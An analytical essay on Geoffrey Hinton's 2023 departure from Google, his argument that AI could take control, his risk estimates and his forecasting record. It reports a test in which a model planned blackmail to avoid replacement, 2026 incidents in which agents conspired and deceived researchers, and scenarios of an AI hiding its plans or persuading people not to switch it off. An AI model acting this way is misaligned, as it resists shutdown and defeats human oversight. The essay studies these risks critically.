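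However, his praise applied only to Google's earlier conduct. He told the Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of its technology until the previous year. SiliconANGLE kept that qualification, but Prakash left it out. At EmTech he said that Google was very responsible "to begin with". He told Lazarus that Google had chatbots for a long time and held them back, which a company can do only while it is in the lead. He said Google had "no choice" but to follow once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money and Microsoft had released them. He told Bartlett that even Google's earlier caution might have come partly from a wish to protect its very good reputation.

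Hinton was therefore praising what Google did up to 2022 and excusing what it did afterwards. The excuse is weaker than the praise, because Google could have held back in 2023, although doing so would have been expensive. Hinton thought such a sacrifice was unrealistic in a capitalist system, so he blamed competition rather than the companies. But many Google employees believed there had been "ethical lapses" in the company's AI development, according to an April 2023 Bloomberg report cited by Popular Science. Hinton did not address their complaints in his remarks that week.

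Hinton gave away no secrets. The closest he came was saying that Google had systems much like ChatGPT about a year before ChatGPT appeared. It was already public knowledge that Google had unreleased chatbots, because in July 2022 it had fired an engineer who claimed publicly that one of them was sentient. Google said the engineer had violated its employment and data security policies. Hinton's warning relied on reasoning that anyone could check without access to Google's files.

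By leaving, he also gave up the chance to work on safety inside one of the few companies with the largest models, on terms he describes as very generous. He had no programme to promote instead. "I'm not a policy guy," he told the Guardian, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), although politicians were soon asking for his advice. Some thought he had waited too long. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told reporters she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there, according to a separate Fortune report (2023).

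### Protest, whistleblowing or retirement

Hinton said on the day the news broke that he was not leaving because of anything Google had done, and he has repeated this since. He told Bartlett that being "cross with anything Google was doing" was not why he left. According to a commentary from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), many people at first assumed he was criticizing the company, but his departure was unlike the disputes in which Mitchell and Timnit Gebru left. He did object to the speed of the whole industry, including Google. But he does not seem to have asked Google to change course, and he has never suggested that he would have stayed if it had.

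The label "whistleblower" has a better basis, because Hinton used the image himself. He told Tapper that he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle" and say that people should worry seriously about how to stop AI from getting control over them. Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* reports the full remark but omits "sort of" from the headline. The qualifier matters because whistleblowers normally reveal wrongdoing that an organisation has hidden. Hinton accused nobody of wrongdoing and revealed nothing hidden. He gave an expert's opinion about a technology that several companies were developing openly.

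The last of the three descriptions, "retired", was Google's and is now Hinton's own. It is the most accurate of the three for what happened to his job, but on its own it would suggest that he stopped working. He chose the date with publicity in mind and then took up a new occupation. By December 2025 he was telling Zhao that he was too old for further research and that his mission was to warn people about the risks of AI.

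### How much he regrets

The Times reported that "a part of" Hinton now regretted his life's work. This was the reporter's paraphrase; the direct quotation was Hinton consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". The most widely repeated claim about his departure is the broader one that he regrets his life's work. The headline on Prakash's article for Fortune stated the regret without qualification and attributed it to the difficulty of stopping bad actors from misusing AI. Hinton had talked about bad actors in the same interview, but the Times article reported that remark separately from the one about regret.

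DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* wrongly credited Hinton with the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", which comes from the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Hinton did not sign that letter.

Hinton soon played down the regret. "I don't really have regrets," he told Lazarus on the day the Times article appeared. Asked about it on stage at EmTech two days later, he said he had been mulling the question over and gave nearly the same answer. In October, U of T News' *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI* (2023) reported that he had also told the television programme 60 Minutes he had no regrets, because the technology could do so much good. Perhaps he was more troubled when he spoke to the Times than he later let on. But the claim that he regrets his life's work, without qualification, contradicts what he has said on the record.

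He has defended himself in two ways. One is the excuse that somebody else would have done it, which is largely true of backpropagation, since others already had. It is weaker as a moral defence, because everyone in a race can say the same thing, including the people now building the systems he warns about. Timing also weakens the excuse. Hinton says he pushed neural networks for 50 years because so few people believed in them, which suggests that they would have arrived later without him. He evidently thinks individuals can make that kind of difference, since he told Bartlett the field would have accepted neural networks much sooner if Alan Turing or John von Neumann had lived longer. If his work brought today's AI forward by even a few years, people had that much less time to learn how to control it. He called his defence "the normal excuse" to the Times and "the standard excuse" to Lazarus,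 which suggests that he doesn't put much weight on it either.

The other defence is that he could not have known. He told Lazarus that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain. He considered his choice of field "a wise decision at the time", even if it looks unlucky in hindsight. At EmTech he said that the present stage of AI "was not foreseeable". This is a better argument, because it is reasonable to judge a decision by what the person could have known when making it.

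An exchange from 2015 makes it less convincing. That year Hinton, already at Google, gave the keynote speech at a conference at the Royal Society in London. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation between the two men afterwards. The blog post *Horikoshi among us today* (2015) reprints it. Bostrom was well known for arguing that superintelligent machines could be catastrophic. Hinton told him he did not expect AI before 2070, but was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people," Hinton said, and he thought agencies like America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

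Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb. According to the Times, when people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." In the same sentence, Oppenheimer said that people argue about what to do with a discovery only after they have had their technical success, which is a fair summary of Hinton's career up to 2023. By then, the Times reported, Hinton had stopped using the paraphrase.

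Hinton had expected governments to use AI against their own people, but he carried on because the work was exciting. He left this out when he described his calculation of benefits and risks to Lazarus, and the answer he gave Bostrom seems more candid. He could reasonably say in 2023 that he had not foreseen machines escaping human control so soon, but the danger of takeover was foreseeable, since Bostrom was warning about it while Hinton was still carrying on with the work. Hinton acknowledged this in 2025, when he told Bartlett that he had been slow to recognise a risk that other people had seen 20 years earlier.

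Bartlett also asked him what he would have done differently. Hinton said he had been obsessed with work and wished he had spent more time with his wife, and with his children when they were little. He advised listeners not to abandon an intuition until they have worked out for themselves why it is wrong, and cited his persistence with neural networks as an example of an intuition that had been right.

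## His argument that AI could take control, and the odds he gives

The risk that Hinton admits he recognised late is that people will build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them. He usually gives the argument piecemeal, in interviews, with the same handful of examples. It comes to five claims:

1. AI will become more intelligent than people.
2. Systems that pursue goals form subgoals, and gaining control and staying in operation help with almost any goal.
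3. A more intelligent system can persuade people to let it act.
4. Competition between companies and between states keeps anyone from stopping.
5. Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones.

If all five are true, people will probably build a system that has a reason to take control, and they will have no reliable way to prevent it. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Disaster isn't certain, because "rarely" allows exceptions, and Hinton puts his hopes in those.

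He bases the claim about intelligence largely on the ability of digital copies to share weights. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked him about LeCun's view that models trained mostly on text are too limited to be dangerous. Hinton replied that AI was getting better at reasoning and at modelling the world, according to the transcript Digital Watch published as *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Thompson then raised *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers who found that reasoning models broke down as logic puzzles got harder. Hinton said that people also give up on problems that are far too hard for them, and that nobody concludes from this that they can't reason at all.

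Thompson reasonably objected that a system that gives up on very hard problems presumably can't solve the ones involved in overpowering humanity. Hinton answered that it depends how smart the systems get. They have since become much smarter, and AI has settled open research problems in mathematics, which would be unlikely if its reasoning had a low ceiling. However, being good at proofs is still some way from being able to outmanoeuvre a government.

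### Subgoals

A subgoal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts because it helps to reach the goal it was given. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can't do anything complicated without subgoals. Hinton's usual example is a trip from Europe to North America, for which the traveller first has to reach an airport. He then points out that one subgoal, to "get more power", is useful for nearly everything. Staying in operation is another, because a system can't finish its task after someone has switched it off. He told Thompson that agents would get a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself, saying that they would work out the need to preserve themselves rather than have an instinct for it.

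As Thompson summarised it, LeCun's answer is that an AI would have bad intentions only if its designers built them in, since they choose its goals. Hinton argues that even an agent given a harmless goal can end up resisting being switched off. He also doubts that designers have the control LeCun assumes, because a network's behaviour comes from its training data. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he compared people's control over such a system to their control over a child.

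The airport example also suggests a better objection than LeCun's. Travellers buy a ticket instead of seizing the airport because the ticket is enough and a seizure would be difficult and dangerous. Hinton himself said that more power would help an agent "other things being equal", but they usually aren't equal when the task is modest and the agent is closely supervised.

He needs to add that taking control gets easier as the gap in ability widens, and he came close to saying so in September 2026. He told The Atlantic that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task required it (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). But he thought an AI much smarter than people would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". His argument is therefore strongest for very capable systems with open-ended goals, and rather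 weak for a program that books flights.

In 2025 Hinton's main evidence was a test in which a language model resorted to blackmail. As he described it to One Decision, researchers let the model read emails showing that an engineer was having an affair, then told it that this engineer was about to replace it with a better AI. The model planned to threaten the engineer with exposure. Hinton told Thompson that nobody had trained it to do this, and that it had absorbed a lot of text from the internet and "figured that was a good policy".

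Hinton's account combines two explanations. If the model was imitating blackmail plots from its training data, more carefully chosen data might improve its behavior. If it reasoned that it had to survive to achieve its goal, the problem would be harder to fix, because the same reasoning applies to any goal. Only the second explanation supports the claim about subgoals, and Hinton's account doesn't settle which is right. The researchers had also supplied the motive and the compromising emails.

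### An AI told to reduce carbon dioxide

Hinton gave The Atlantic the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that whoever gave the order can't have meant that, because they wanted a better world for people to live in.

Up to this point, more intelligence makes the AI safer. The danger of an AI misreading a request also looks fairly narrow, because it requires an agent that can kill eight billion people but can't understand a simple request. Language models already understand requests like this one.

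An agent can know what people meant without caring about it. A tax lawyer may understand exactly what lawmakers intended and still use a loophole. Hinton told The Atlantic that a more intelligent AI might be safer if "its main concern is our well-being", but that the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal they are given.

Suppose training has produced an agent that cares only about the carbon dioxide reading. It understands that people would object to its plan and switch it off, so it has a reason to hide the plan until they can no longer interfere. The more intelligent it is, the better it will be at anticipating their objections and getting around them. Greater intelligence would help if the agent had merely misunderstood what people wanted, but it makes the problem worse when the agent's aims conflict with theirs. The danger therefore depends on which problem people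 face, and researchers can only partly check what aims a network has learned.

Hinton's description of current systems is too simple. AI companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, so the models don't pursue just any goal. That training may not hold up when an agent works for days on a difficult task.

### The agent incidents of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Hinton could point to events outside staged tests. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In Hinton's account, as Ma relates it, the agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, but they also worked out how to collaborate and conspired to deceive the human researchers about what they had done. In September, OpenAI disclosed more hacks by its agents, some of which took place after it had added safeguards.

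Hinton told the Guardian in October that, a few years earlier, people had dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

These incidents are better evidence for subgoals than the blackmail test is. By Hinton's account, the agents cooperated and covered their tracks because it helped, though nobody had asked them to do either. Some hacks also came after the new safeguards, which counts against the hope that engineers will fix such problems as they appear.

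The incidents are much weaker evidence for a takeover. "It's all happened" is true of agents conspiring, but not of agents that nobody can stop. People had told the agents to find an exploit, so the attack came from taking an instruction much too far, not from an ambition of the agents' own. Nothing in Hinton's account suggests that they wanted to keep power once the task was over, and people did find out.

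### Persuasion and the off switch

Kate McCann, a host of One Decision, asked Hinton whether people couldn't just turn a dangerous AI off at the wall. He called this "the obvious sensible question" and said that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had suggested a big off button. Hinton objected that an AI much more intelligent than people could convince whoever was in charge of the button that pressing it would be a terrible mistake. He said it might also interfere with the machinery behind the button, since by then AI would be allocating work to the data centres and nobody would understand what it was doing.

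Since 2023, Hinton has warned that AI could manipulate people. He told 60 Minutes that year that it would be good at this because it would have read every novel and all of Machiavelli (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*). On One Decision, he added that Donald Trump had invaded the US Capitol without going there, just by talking.

The Trump example slightly weakens Hinton's argument. Trump was president at the time and had millions of devoted followers, yet most people who heard him stayed at home. Persuasion depends on trust and position as well as cleverness. A company could also require several people to agree before anyone overrode a shutdown, and keep them from talking to the system. Hinton's worry about the machinery is harder to answer, particularly if copies of the weights exist elsewhere.

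Hinton's argument may not depend on AI's ability to persuade people as much as he suggests. Companies are already giving AI agents access to their computers because it saves money. If that continues, AI could control a great deal before it needs to persuade anyone.

### Why he thinks nobody will stop

In his May 2023 talk at EmTech, Hinton called AI development "just inevitable" under capitalism or competition between countries such as the US and China, according to MIT Sloan. When One Decision co-host Richard Dearlove suggested something like a disarmament treaty, Hinton said it wouldn't work. He argued that nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, whereas AI will be very useful in medicine, education and most industries, so nobody will give it up. He added that a treaty would also be much harder to monitor, because inspectors would need access to every server and no country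 would allow that.

Competition affects what companies build as well as how fast they build it. Lichtenberg reports that in 2026 Hinton compared this competition to human evolution, in which rivalry between bands produced creatures that are loyal to their own group and can be "extremely nasty to the other tribe". Hinton doubts that companies' race to make the smartest AI that can do the most things will produce beings that are nice to people. This also bears on LeCun's objection, since designers under commercial pressure may not choose the goals they would otherwise prefer.

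Hinton thinks financial and legal pressures constrain even a cautious company. In the newsletter article *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he says that Anthropic has to raise money to keep up with its rivals, and that publicly listed companies are legally required to try to maximise profits but not "to not wipe out human beings". His point about money is stronger than his legal point, which overstates the law. Company directors have a good deal of discretion, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit.

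Hinton himself cites a counterexample, the Cold War, when bitter enemies cooperated to avoid a nuclear war. He told One Decision that countries won't stop building AI but could work together to prevent an AI takeover, because none of them wants one. These two claims are consistent, since a country loses much less by sharing a method for making AI safe than by giving up AI. But they also mean that competition is less of an obstacle than "inevitable" implies.

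By September 2026 OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's call to slow the development of the most advanced models. Hinton said this was better than nothing but not good enough. Two months later he questioned Anthropic's argument that it should carry on in case China develops the technology first. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), the interviewer placed him firmly among those who want to slow AI development quickly. He now seems to think that companies could slow down, though he still doesn't expect anyone to stop.

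### Whether people could control something smarter

Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he knew of very few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. His one good example was a baby and its mother, and he pointed out that evolution had put a lot of work into that arrangement. (It is also the source of his later proposal to give AI "maternal instincts".)

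There are many other examples among adults. Brilliant scientists take orders from politicians, and company boards dismiss executives who know far more about the business than they do. Laws, contracts and control of the money give the politicians and boards this power. But the people in these examples are fairly close in ability, and the more intelligent ones need the others' cooperation. Hinton compares superintelligence to an adult and people to a three-year-old. Nobody knows whether institutions would still work across a gap that size.

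Dearlove asked whether AI could control AI. Hinton said this was the only hope, and that whoever has the most resources must build very powerful, benevolent AI that can restrain the malicious kind. He doesn't think people can build something smarter than themselves that is unable to wipe them out, so "it mustn't want to". He is giving up on control in the ordinary sense, which brings him closer to LeCun than either of them usually admits. Both think safety depends on the goals that AI ends up with, though LeCun expects designers to get them right and Hinton says nobody knows how.

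### Where 10 to 20% comes from

Hinton used to put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%. In the BBC interview of December 2024 he said 10 to 20%, and newspapers reported that he had shortened the odds of human extinction within 30 years. However, he had already given that range, and explained how he got it, in June 2024 at a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

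"I actually think the risk is more than 50 percent," Hinton said. He said he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20 percent takes account of the opinions of everybody he knows. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes the higher figure but omits the rest of his answer. Most news reports have given only the lower range.

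Hinton hasn't described a formula, but a weighted average shows how far he may be deferring to his colleagues. If $w$ is the weight he gives his own estimate, then

$$p = w \, p_{\text{own}} + (1 - w) \, p_{\text{others}}$$

In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years at 5%. If Hinton's own estimate is 50% and his colleagues' is 5%, a weighted average of 10 to 20% gives his own estimate between about a tenth and a third of the weight, and theirs at least twice as much as his.

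Deferring like this is reasonable if the others have thought about the question as carefully as he has, since their disagreement is then evidence that he has missed something. But a reader who takes 10 to 20% as Hinton's own judgement, and then lowers it because LeCun disagrees, counts LeCun's disagreement twice.

The range has also been applied to different events. In April 2025, CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* applied it to the risk that AI eventually takes control. Lichtenberg applies it to the risk of extinction within 30 years, as does The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, in which three of five experts said AI poses no such risk. When Thompson asked about a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, Hinton said "more or less, yes", and confirmed he meant a 20% chance of losing everyone rather than the certain loss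 of 20% of people.

An AI takeover should be more likely than an extinction that results from one, because some AI systems might take control and keep people alive, as Hinton's remark about a very benevolent superintelligence implies. The time limits also matter, since at a constant yearly risk, 20% in 20 years is about 1.1% a year and 10% in 30 years is about 0.35%, a threefold difference. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all term for several paths to catastrophe, which fairly describes how people have used Hinton's number.

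Reports in the autumn of 2026 still gave his figure as 10 to 20%. In November he told Kennedy only that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating people. But since 2024 he has begun to expect dangerous AI sooner, and he thinks that things people once dismissed as science fiction have happened. Both should have raised an estimate for a fixed period, unless he also thinks people have become better at preventing disaster, and he doesn't talk as if they have. The range now seems to mean mainly that the risk is serious but not overwhelming.

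### What such a number can mean

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's forecasts in general and said that his figure was "not grounded on science". Huang is right that the figure doesn't come from an experiment or a set of records. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from data on millions of houses, but there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the chance that AI takes control.

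Hinton told Thompson that all such numbers are "just gut feelings", and in April 2025 he called his own a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He thought nearly all experts could agree that the chance of a takeover was between 1% and 99%. Expecting even that much agreement was optimistic, because LeCun has put the risk of catastrophe below 0.01%.

The number is a degree of belief. It states how strongly Hinton finds the argument convincing, after allowing for people who don't. A rough way to see what it involves is to give each of the five claims a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true, and multiply. If each is 70% likely, the result is

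$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17$$

which is inside his public range. At 90% each, the result is 59%, close to his private view. So fairly small differences in confidence about each step can separate "probably not" from "probably". The calculation shouldn't be taken too seriously, since AI might gain control without persuading anyone, for example, but it does show why sensible people can hear the same argument and give very different odds.

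In the Guardian interview that Constantin reports, Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. If someone told you there was a 10% chance of a bus crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". The analogy works in one respect, since a passenger doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10% or 5% to decide against boarding, and a reasonable person would stay off at 1%. When everyone's lives are at stake, even a very imprecise estimate can justify a lot of caution. Huang's charge also applies to anyone who puts the risk at zero, since that number has no scientific basis either.

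The analogy assumes that the passenger has some reason to believe the warning. The 10% figure alone doesn't provide one, so the case depends on the five claims and the evidence for them. The analogy also suggests a different remedy from Hinton's. A passenger can easily wait for the next bus, but Hinton believes that nobody will stop developing AI and that its benefits are enormous. His position is closer to that of someone already on the bus who wants the driver to have the brakes checked.

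The If Anyone Builds It website also argues that a single probability hides what people could do about the danger. Someone may give high odds because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, or because they think people could prevent it and won't. The website argues for several probabilities, each for a different response by society. This would suit Hinton, whose 10 to 20% combines a guess about machines with one about how governments and companies will respond. He told Kennedy that people could still do many things but are "not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

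Hinton's figure is not unusual. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Many specialists therefore share his worry, though they may well be relying on gut feelings too.

### Misuse, jobs and inequality

Hinton has always warned about other dangers besides a takeover. The week he left Google, he told Reuters that AI might prove a more urgent threat than climate change, because the solution to climate change was at least clear ("just stop burning carbon"). Fortune (2023) reported that he was also concerned about job losses and about people using AI to gain power by dividing society. That October he told 60 Minutes that a whole class of people might become unemployed, which Hogg described as Hinton's biggest immediate worry. He also asked governments to promise not to build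 battlefield robots. Nolan reported in 2025 that Hinton had changed his stance and was now worried about jobs, but he had evidently been worried about them since at least 2023.

Hinton compared AI's effect on work to the Industrial Revolution's. One man with a mechanical digger replaced 20 ditch diggers, and people moved from jobs that needed strength to jobs that needed intelligence. Once machines have intelligence too, he asked Thompson, "what else have we got?" Thompson mentioned evidence from call centres that AI helps the lowest-paid workers most. Hinton expected call centres to end up with a few people supervising AI that knows more than the staff ever did, though he stressed that he was a scientist, not an economist.

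Hinton accepts that higher productivity doesn't always eliminate jobs. He told One Decision about a niece who answers letters for a health service. Each reply used to take her 25 minutes and now takes five because a chatbot drafts it. A health service can use the time saved to do more, since demand for medical care is almost unlimited. Where demand is limited, an employer needs a fifth of the staff. He expects the rich to get richer as a result. He thinks a universal basic income would keep the unemployed from starving but wouldn't restore the dignity that comes with work.

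Most of this argument is about how societies share wealth. "That's not AI's fault," Hinton said in September 2025. "That is the capitalist system." It doesn't depend on his argument that AI could take control, because AI that never formed a dangerous subgoal could still put millions of people out of work, and a government could use obedient AI for mass surveillance.

Lichtenberg describes a shift in Hinton's emphasis, from bad actors and loss of control in 2023 to unemployment and profits in 2025, and then in 2026 to what kind of beings companies are creating. Hinton had mentioned nearly all of these topics in his first months of speaking out, and the larger change is that he now sounds more concrete and more urgent. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises an October 2026 interview in which he discussed which jobs will go first, such as junior programming and data analysis, and how children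 should use AI. According to Huxiu, Hinton thought people might have only a year or two left to prepare.

A week later the Guardian published an interview in which he said that "we're creating alien beings" and that we have only a couple of years to adapt. In November he told Kennedy that AI was nearly able to develop its own successors without human help. If he is right, the takeover he once considered very distant could come before the worst of the unemployment.

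## His record as a forecaster and what his critics say

Most people can't check the reasoning behind Hinton's warnings, so they have to decide how far to trust him. His earlier forecasts are some help, though few included a date or were worded precisely enough to test.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the 1970s | Neural networks will learn to do complicated things | Right, but he set no deadline |
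| 2015 | No AI before 2070 | Almost certainly far too late |
| 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten, so people should stop training them | Partly right about reading scans, wrong about jobs |
| Until early 2023 | Machines smarter than people are 30 to 50 years away, or more | He withdrew it in 2023 |
| May 2023 | They may be 20 years away, or five | Open (the dates run from 2028 to 2043) |
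| December 2025 | In 2026 AI will improve and become able to replace many more jobs | Right about the improvement, hard to score on jobs |
| December 2025 | Within a few years AI will do month-long software tasks, and projects will need very few people | Open |

The most impressive part of Hinton's forecasting record is his decades-long belief that neural networks would work. It is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because a prediction that something will eventually work has no deadline and so can't be proved wrong. Many scientists also spend their careers on unfashionable ideas that fail, and journalists don't ask them for predictions.

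Hinton has mostly underestimated progress toward general AI. AI's recent results in mathematics make both 2070 and "30 to 50 years" look much too distant. He revised his estimate only after seeing the new chatbots work, so he noticed the change early but did not predict it. Even the revised estimate may have been too cautious. When CNN asked him in December 2025 whether he was more worried than in 2023, he said that AI had "progressed even faster than I thought" (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*).

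His forecasts for 2026 come from the same interview. His forecast that AI would improve was correct but very safe. His forecast about jobs is hard to score, because he predicted that AI would be able to replace workers, and employers may not use it that way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Snap and Block have given AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people. But a company that wants to cut costs may find AI a convenient explanation.

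Hinton also said that roughly every seven months AI can complete tasks twice as long as before. A month's work is about 160 hours, which is a little over seven doublings from a one-hour task:

$$7 \times \log_2 160 \approx 51 \text{ months}$$

If the trend holds, AI would go from hour-long to month-long software tasks in just over four years, which fits his "few years". His further claim that software projects will then need very few people doesn't follow from the trend. It also depends on how AI's abilities affect a profession, which he had misjudged before.

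### Radiologists

At the 2016 Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has already run off the cliff. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that in five years deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would outperform them. According to Data Skeptic, he added that "it might be ten years", but later accounts often omit this. A commenter in the 2023 discussion thread *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* put the longer deadline at November 2026.

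That deadline has passed, and the United States has more radiologists than it had in 2016. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate by the economist Christoph Herpfer that their number grew by about 10% in ten years. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that the country offered a record 1,208 radiology residency positions in 2025. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) gives a figure of 1,241 for 2026, with 97.6% filled. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, more than 7,000 radiology jobs were open, about a fifth of them for over 60 days.

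These figures reflect a shortage of radiologists. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports, in *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, that the number of radiologists per 100,000 people has stayed between 11.1 and 11.5 since 2010. That is about 39,000 radiologists nationwide. A radiology residency takes five or six years, so if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in about 2022. Since at least a thousand enter the profession each year, the country would now have 4,000 to 5,000 fewer radiologists, a loss of more than a tenth of the profession.

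The technical half of the forecast was more accurate. Smithsonian magazine considers Hinton correct that doctors now have a "silicon-based colleague" that equals or exceeds their performance. That is true for many single questions, such as whether a chest scan contains a nodule. But Gans, an economist who was in the room in 2016, cites the writer Deena Mousa's finding that most of these models detect one condition in one type of image. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them in a day and know which to use. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, nevertheless thinks AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* counters that AI isn't ready to replace them on any meaningful scale.

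In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly about AI replacing radiologists and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This defence is hard to reconcile with his advice to stop training radiologists, which concerned the whole job, whatever he had in mind.

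Hinton was franker in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, transcribed as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called his forecast about radiologists "a bad prediction." He said he had been wrong partly because demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people have many more scans when scans get cheaper. He also said he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job in which he only interpreted scans.

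A rough calculation shows how much these two mistakes matter. Gans puts diagnosis at about a third of a radiologist's time, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Suppose AI halves the time spent on diagnosis. The work per case falls by a sixth, but there are 25% more cases:

$$\frac{5}{6} \times 1.25 \approx 1.04$$

By one calculation, hospitals would need 4% more radiologists than before even if software doubled the speed of diagnosis. The calculation assumes that the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of cases. It also leaves out rules such as Medicare's requirement that a licensed physician do the final reading of any scan it pays for.

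In the June interview, Hinton said he hadn't thought of the forecast as a public statement, "just a lecture at a hospital". He seems to have misremembered. He did make the forecast at a hospital, but he also made it on camera at a conference and repeated it to a journalist for a magazine profile. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but this time he gave no date.

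### "All of his predictions have been wrong"

Hinton's radiology forecast has become the standard argument against listening to him, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia has used it most. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* reported that Huang had used it as a cautionary tale about forecasts of mass unemployment. In September, Constantin reports, Huang said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's podcast, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." According to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026), Huang also said that the track record of AI doomers in general was "literally horrible" and that their talk could frighten young people out of going to college.

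Taken literally, Huang's statement is false. Hinton predicted that neural networks would work, and Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies by selling the chips that train them. Several of his other forecasts are still open. Those that have clearly failed include his estimates that general AI was a long way off, which were wrong because he expected slower progress. That error doesn't support the criticism that he exaggerates what AI will do.

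Huang has a much better case on jobs. He distinguishes the tasks in a job from its purpose. As reported in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), he argues that a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients, and that reading scans faster let hospitals treat more people, which created work for doctors. He expects the same for software engineers even if AI writes 90% of the code. Hinton now says something similar about radiology, but they disagree about how many other jobs are like it. Hinton doesn't think call-centre work is.

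It is doubtful that one profession can show much about the others. Gans likens radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their disappearance wouldn't have proved that other jobs were doomed, but their survival lets people feel more confident about those jobs. The comparison works for the AI of the past ten years, most of it software that answers one question about one kind of image. Herpfer also finds radiology reassuring, but only if AI doesn't become generally as capable as people, which Hinton expects it to do.

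Hinton replied in October that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. That fairly describes his 10 to 20% estimate, but he was specific about radiologists, so the reply does not defend his record. Some of his newer warnings are too vague to count for or against him. In November, Kennedy reported Hinton's view that an AI "Chernobyl" is coming, with no date and no definition of what would qualify.

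Huang has forecast a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). If the world survives to 2030, that will be only weak evidence that his forecast was better than Hinton's. Even if Hinton's 10% applied entirely to the years before then, he would have given survival a 90% chance, so survival would favour Huang's forecast by a ratio of only 10 to 9.

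### What his authority is worth

People who cite Hinton as a reason to worry usually think his warning is evidence of danger because he built the field and builders understand what they build. His Nobel Prize has since made this argument more persuasive to many listeners.

The first step is true, although Hinton shares the credit with many others. The second is weaker. He understands better than almost anyone how a network learns, but he insists that nobody can tell by inspecting a trained network what it will do. Knowing how a machine works is also different from knowing what societies will do with it. Gans draws this distinction in the radiology remark. In his view, the prediction that AI would diagnose from images was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice to stop training doctors depended on "many other factors" outside it.

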